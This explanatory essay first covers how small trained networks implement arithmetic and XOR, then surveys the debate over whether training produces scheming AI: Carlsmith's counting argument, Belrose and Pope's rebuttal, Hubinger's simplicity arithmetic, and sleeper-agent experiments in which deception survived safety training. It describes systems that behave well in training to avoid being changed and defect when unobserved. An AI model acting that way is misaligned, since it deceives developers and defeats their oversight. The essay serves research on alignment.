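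These accounts could describe the same machinery at different scales. A unit that responds to totals ending in 5 looks like a partial rule when studied alone, but together with the units for the other nine digits it could form a circle with ten positions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the common pattern in the modular networks only after grouping the units. It is still uncertain whether the partial rules in language models fit together this way, and different models may add differently.

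### Do the tests single out one explanation?

To test an explanation, researchers usually remove or alter parts of a network and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. More than one explanation can pass. Consider this network for XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1:

ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The network outputs 1 if the result is above ½, and 0 otherwise. The first two units detect that at least one bit is 1 and cancel the case where both are. The last two units each detect one of the cases in which the bits differ. Either pair computes XOR correctly on all four inputs without the other. Six of the 16 possible subsets of the units compute XOR correctly. Of these six, only the two pairs contain no smaller subset that also works. A researcher who looks for the smallest part of the network that still works will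 therefore find two different mechanisms.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that this problem is widespread in small trained networks. They trained networks on simple Boolean functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. In every case, several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also started from an algorithm and looked for it inside the network. Several algorithms matched the effects of interventions, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

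Behaviour and standard internal tests therefore don't always identify a single mechanism. In the modular networks, for example, removing the five key frequencies can't distinguish a Pizza from a Clock, because both use circles and both would be disabled. A better test is whether the scores depend on a − b, as only the Pizza formula predicts. For Zhong and colleagues' network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Méloux and colleagues mention the proposal that an explanation should satisfy several kinds of test. This excludes more candidates, but may still leave more than one.

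### Why a mechanism may look complicated

When a simple function has a complicated mechanism, the network may contain redundant parts or use a different algorithm, or the researchers may have missed a simpler description.

Redundancy explains some cases. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and measured how evenly the work was spread over the 256 units in the first hidden layer. With standard training, it was spread as if about 154 units shared it equally, and about 84 units were nearly unused. When the training gave every unit a gradient of the same size, the work was spread as if about 254 units shared it equally. Both kinds of network used the same Fourier method. Their functions differed slightly, with accuracy on the held-out pairs falling from 99.8% to 97.6%, or by about eight pairs out of 384. But when the researchers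 changed the training only after a network had learned to add, the work spread out with no loss of accuracy.

The spread-out networks were more robust to the deletion of random units. The concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, mainly by using their idle units. The extra units therefore affect how a network responds to damage and retraining, even if they add nothing to the method.

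Showing that two networks use different algorithms requires finding different intermediate results, not just more copies of the same ones. The doughnut and disc patterns differ in this sense, although the researchers who found them emphasise what they have in common. Combining an estimate with a last digit also differs from carrying digits. Errors can help identify such differences. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten, when the estimate is too far off. Forgetting a carry can also cause that mistake, so the errors are useful only together with evidence from inside the network.

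A network can also look complicated because of how researchers describe it. Furuta and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, whereas those trained on addition use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern for multiplication becomes simple if one puts the numbers in a different order. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. To multiply 2 by 6, one can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct, since 12 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7. Multiplication thus becomes addition of exponents modulo 6. If one arranges the numbers by exponent instead of by size, one can see that the network uses a few circles, just as it would for addition.

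## Does the distinction matter for predicting what goals training produces?

Suppose two AI systems behave identically throughout training. One aims to do its tasks well. The other has a different aim and does its tasks well so that its developers won't change it, but it would act differently if it could get away with it. Let t be an input bit that is 1 only when such an opportunity exists. If t is always 0 in training, the systems' truth tables match on every row that training covers but differ on some row with t = 1. The systems therefore compute different functions that fit the training data equally well.

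A third system might contain the same plan behind a condition that no input can meet, like the adder's instruction for sums of squares that leave remainder 3. It would compute the same function as the first system with a different implementation. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that a change in goals has no practical consequences if it doesn't change behaviour in any possible situation. That is right as long as nobody modifies the system, but further training changes the weights and could loosen the condition.

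Predictions about what goals training produces mostly concern differences between functions. If two functions fit the data equally well, the ratio of their probabilities for a Bayesian learner stays the same as in the prior over functions. Several arguments are attempts to estimate that ratio by counting possibilities or judging which ones are simple.

### The counting argument for scheming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the possibility of *scheming*, in which an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose that developers reward a system for collecting gold coins within an *episode*, the stretch of activity that each reward covers. To do well without scheming, the system needs a fairly specific aim, such as valuing the coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can value almost anything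 beyond the episode, such as the amount of hydrogen in the universe, because behaving well now protects its chance to pursue that aim later. Most aims that earn high reward therefore belong to schemers, so, other things being equal, one should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step, which treats all individual systems as equally likely. For example, if Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version: training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to rule it out. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed systems trained by standard methods, while Belrose and Pope put it at perhaps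 0.1% or less.

Training need not produce a schemer even if schemers' goals vastly outnumber other goals. Carlsmith imagines a ratio of 2^100 to 1. If each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps could overcome this, and a large training run may have a million steps. But if schemers and non-schemers have the same loss, fitting the data better removes both in equal proportion, so the extra steps help only if non-schemers do slightly better in training or gradient descent favours their implementations for some other reason.

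### Counting functions

Belrose and Pope test the counting argument on a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. Almost all of these functions give the wrong sum for nearly every other pair. The argument therefore predicts that the network will fail on new pairs, but such networks succeed.

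The networks could have represented the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. So the mistake must be treating all the functions as equally likely.

### Counting implementations

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied in the comments on the essay that one should count implementations instead, including those with irrelevant padding. This reverses the result for addition. In a version of Python that ignores everything after an end marker, the program `lambda a,b:a+b` takes about 120 bits with its marker, which leaves 19,880 bits of a 20,000-bit string free. A program that lists the 992 answers needs about 14,170 bits for the list alone, which leaves at most 5,830 for everything else, including whatever it does on other pairs.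 A uniform draw of 20,000-bit strings therefore favours addition over such a list by more than 2^14,000 to 1.

Hubinger and his critics agree that counting functions directly doesn't work, but they disagree about whether counting implementations gives a reason to expect scheming. Hubinger supposes that all the candidate systems share the same world model and search procedure, and differ only in the description of their aim. Suppose that a non-scheming aim that earns high reward takes 30 bits to describe, and that a long-term aim takes 35, with 20 for "pursue some long-term aim" and 15 to specify which one. If an aim that takes n bits has weight 2^(−n), each particular schemer is less probable than the non-schemer. But if all 2^15 settings of the last 15 bits lead to scheming, the schemers have a total weight of 2^15 · 2^(−35) = 2^(−20), which is 1,024 times the non-schemer's 2^(−30).

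Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, makes the same point in a later discussion of the essay, where he calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". For example, the string "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and if whatever happens to be in memory completes the shorter string, it covers a very large number of goals.

Hubinger's arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are guesses. One commenter pointed out that the calculation allows only one aim for non-schemers. If 2,048 aims of 30 bits each would earn high reward without scheming, their total weight is 2^(−19), twice the schemers' weight. Hubinger accepted the point and defended the model as a simplification.

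The calculation also assumes that a network's implementation has a separate slot for its goal, which could hold any goal while the rest of the network keeps working. Belrose and Pope think this is probably false, because training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. On their view, a "goal" is a summary of behaviour that the network may not represent anywhere. If so, a random change to the weights would be more likely to make the network incompetent than to make it competently pursue a random goal.

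The 2^(−length) weighting is defined over programs, and a function with a short program, such as the identity function, can still be very improbable in a network. So if one goal's program is ten bits shorter than another's in some programming language, that is weak evidence about which goal is more probable in a network. Belrose would be "shocked" if the simplicity bias of networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Hubinger considers a program prior a reasonable first approximation. He would be happy to count weight settings instead, but thinks nobody understands them well enough to do so.

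### Two kinds of simplicity

Carlsmith distinguishes two senses in which people call a trained system simple. *Re-writing simplicity* depends on how long the code would be if the network's algorithm were written in a language such as Python. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) relies on this notion. *Parameter simplicity* depends on how many weights the network uses to encode the algorithm.

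Neither re-writing simplicity nor parameter simplicity is the same as K(f). If a network adds modulo 113 by storing the whole table, its re-written algorithm is long, although one line of Python computes the same function. Re-writing simplicity therefore depends on the method the network uses and, like K(f), on the programming language. Parameter simplicity avoids the dependence on language by counting parameters, which the network has in limited supply, but Carlsmith leaves open how to measure it.

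Carlsmith warns against a third usage, in which "simple" just means "probable". In a town of a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". On this usage, it is circular to argue that something is probable because it is simple. Carlsmith suspects that the upper bound on P(f) from K(f) is nearly as uninformative, because it holds for any distribution over weights. The bound is informative if one fixes the language in advance and counts the length of the distribution's description, but even then it gives no reason to think that a particular simple goal is probable.

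### How much does a simpler aim save?

A schemer's aim can be simpler than honesty or helpfulness, because many different aims could motivate scheming. Carlsmith estimates how many weights this could save in a network with a trillion of them. If the network devotes 1% of its weights to at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights on average. A schemer whose aim took a single weight instead would save about a millionth of the network's weights.

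Even this is too generous, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. Both systems therefore have to represent the concept, and they differ only in which concept serves as the aim. If the network has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, a simpler label saves at most about 50 of the network's trillion weights, or one twenty-billionth.

Scheming also takes extra reasoning. The system has to work out that good behaviour serves its aim and keep checking whether it is time to stop behaving well. Carlsmith supposes that the first task takes ten steps in a network that can perform up to 10,000 in sequence, which would be 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra reasoning counts against scheming more than the simpler aim counts in its favour, though both effects could be too small to matter.

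The comparison comes out differently if one changes the rule by which training favours simplicity:

| What training favours | Effect of a label 50 bits shorter | Effect of running 0.1% longer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving more resources for the task | frees 50 weights in a trillion | uses 10 steps in 10,000 |
| Short programs, with weight 2^(−length) | multiplies the probability by about 10^15 | none |
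| Short, fast programs, with weight 2^(−length)/time | multiplies the probability by about 10^15 | divides the probability by 1.001 |

Carlsmith's conclusion follows from the first row, where simplicity matters because spare weights can improve performance. In the other rows, the schemer's simpler aim is strongly favored. Guess-and-check resembles the second row more than the first. If a system needs 50 extra weights to have specific values, each out of 16 possible values, a random draw is 2^200 times less likely to produce it. Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random, and how closely it follows the prior is the disputed question in the earlier experiments. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a schemer's aim in a real network.

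### Myopic imitators

A program-length prior doesn't always favour schemers. An essay on *myopic imitators*, written under Hubinger's mentorship, compares possible algorithms for a system trained to imitate people. A myopic imitator produces what a person would say without considering the consequences of saying it. To predict text, a network already needs some model of how people respond, so the imitator can call that model with the right person and context. Under the essay's assumptions, myopic imitators usually have shorter descriptions than their deceptive competitors. But one of the two leading myopic candidates is undesirable because it predicts only what the training set would contain, and it generalises terribly in some cases.

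The result depends on the strong assumptions that the network amounts to a program with reusable functions and an internal interpreter, and that training chooses at random among the programs that fit, with a preference for short ones. The author is confident that current networks don't meet these conditions and describes these networks as working more by circuits and interpolation. The result is therefore a limiting case, and the author recommends the method more than the conclusion.

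An algorithm's complexity under this method depends heavily on the language used to describe it. Inside such a network, a function that the rest of the program uses often would get a short name, and one used half as often would get a name one bit longer. An algorithm made of four 15-bit names takes 60 bits. If people have written enough about it for the network to store it among the trillion most notable things, a pointer of about 40 bits is enough. Saving about 20 bits makes the algorithm about a million times more probable under the essay's prior. To avoid making the deceptive algorithms more probable by writing about them, the author put the detailed comparison in a document that web crawlers were unlikely to collect.

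### Which space should one count?

The counting argument is still in use. A resource page for *If Anyone Builds It*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says an AI might not aim at what its developers trained it for because "there are many ways to perform well in training." *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares counting arguments to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are picked at random, 1/2 if the chord is drawn at right angles to a radius through a random point on it, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is picked at random inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to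 choose the chord. Similarly, a counting argument can give different answers about what goals training produces, depending on whether it counts aims, functions, programs or weights.

A commenter replied that one could count all settings of the weights in an enormous transformer, stored at a fixed precision, and that only a vanishingly small fraction of the settings that produce a superintelligence would produce a friendly one. The essay's author found this a more reasonable starting point but answered that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, yet evolution produces legged animals easily.

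Counting weights removes part of Bertrand's difficulty, because engineers draw the starting weights from a known distribution. But these draws almost never produce a competent system. Counting only the competent ones gives the result of guess-and-check, and the comparison with evolution shows that a process of many small steps may produce a different result. Hubinger's 2022 talk therefore considers two cases separately, one in which the route training takes strongly affects the result and one in which it hardly does.

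### Evidence from trained systems

Training data can sometimes directly separate two goals that a system might learn. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the system learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training episodes fixed this. A vast number of other functions also fitted the new data, so the success is evidence against the idea that training picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit.

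Byrnes replied that scheming is a different case. Moving the coin exposes a system that has only learned to go right, but a capable schemer would fetch the coin wherever it was. More varied training can't separate two functions that differ only on inputs that never appear in training. The game-playing system was far too limited to scheme, so its good behaviour is little evidence about systems that could.

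Belrose and Pope expect networks to be biased against scheming, because they favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change. A schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it is safe to do so. The experiments with random weights support the claim that this general bias exists. But a useful language model must already give a very different answer when someone adds "not" to a question, so training can overcome the bias where the task requires it. It is less clear whether training would also overcome it to produce a schemer's abrupt change in behaviour, which is not rewarded in training.

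Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use singular learning theory to describe how a bias could work against the developers' intentions. Suppose that an intended solution fits the data slightly better, but an unintended one has a lower local learning coefficient λ. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the unintended solution is roughly

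(difference in λ) · log n − (difference in loss) · n.

If the coefficients differ by 50 and the losses by 0.001 per example, the learner favors the unintended solution until it has seen about 670,000 examples, and the more accurate one after that. If the two solutions fit equally well, as a perfect schemer and an honest system would, the difference in loss is zero, and more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the solution with the smaller coefficient. With a difference of 1 in λ and a million examples, the odds in favor of that solution are about a million to one.

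The formula doesn't indicate which solution has the lower coefficient, and a low coefficient needn't mean a short program. Gradient descent also isn't Bayesian, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which it followed the predicted order. Small transformers first approached a solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to a more accurate one with a higher coefficient. In this experiment, the simpler solution generalised and the later one memorised.

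Hubinger also points to experiments in which he and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively and then gave them safety training. The deception disappeared in small models but persisted in large ones. He first said this disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. A critic in the same discussion objected that the researchers had put the deception there themselves, and Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong. The experiments show that training may not remove a deceptive implementation that is already present, but not how often ordinary training would produce one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates the chance that training produces harmful long-term goals as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on a system's inductive biases and the context in which people use it.
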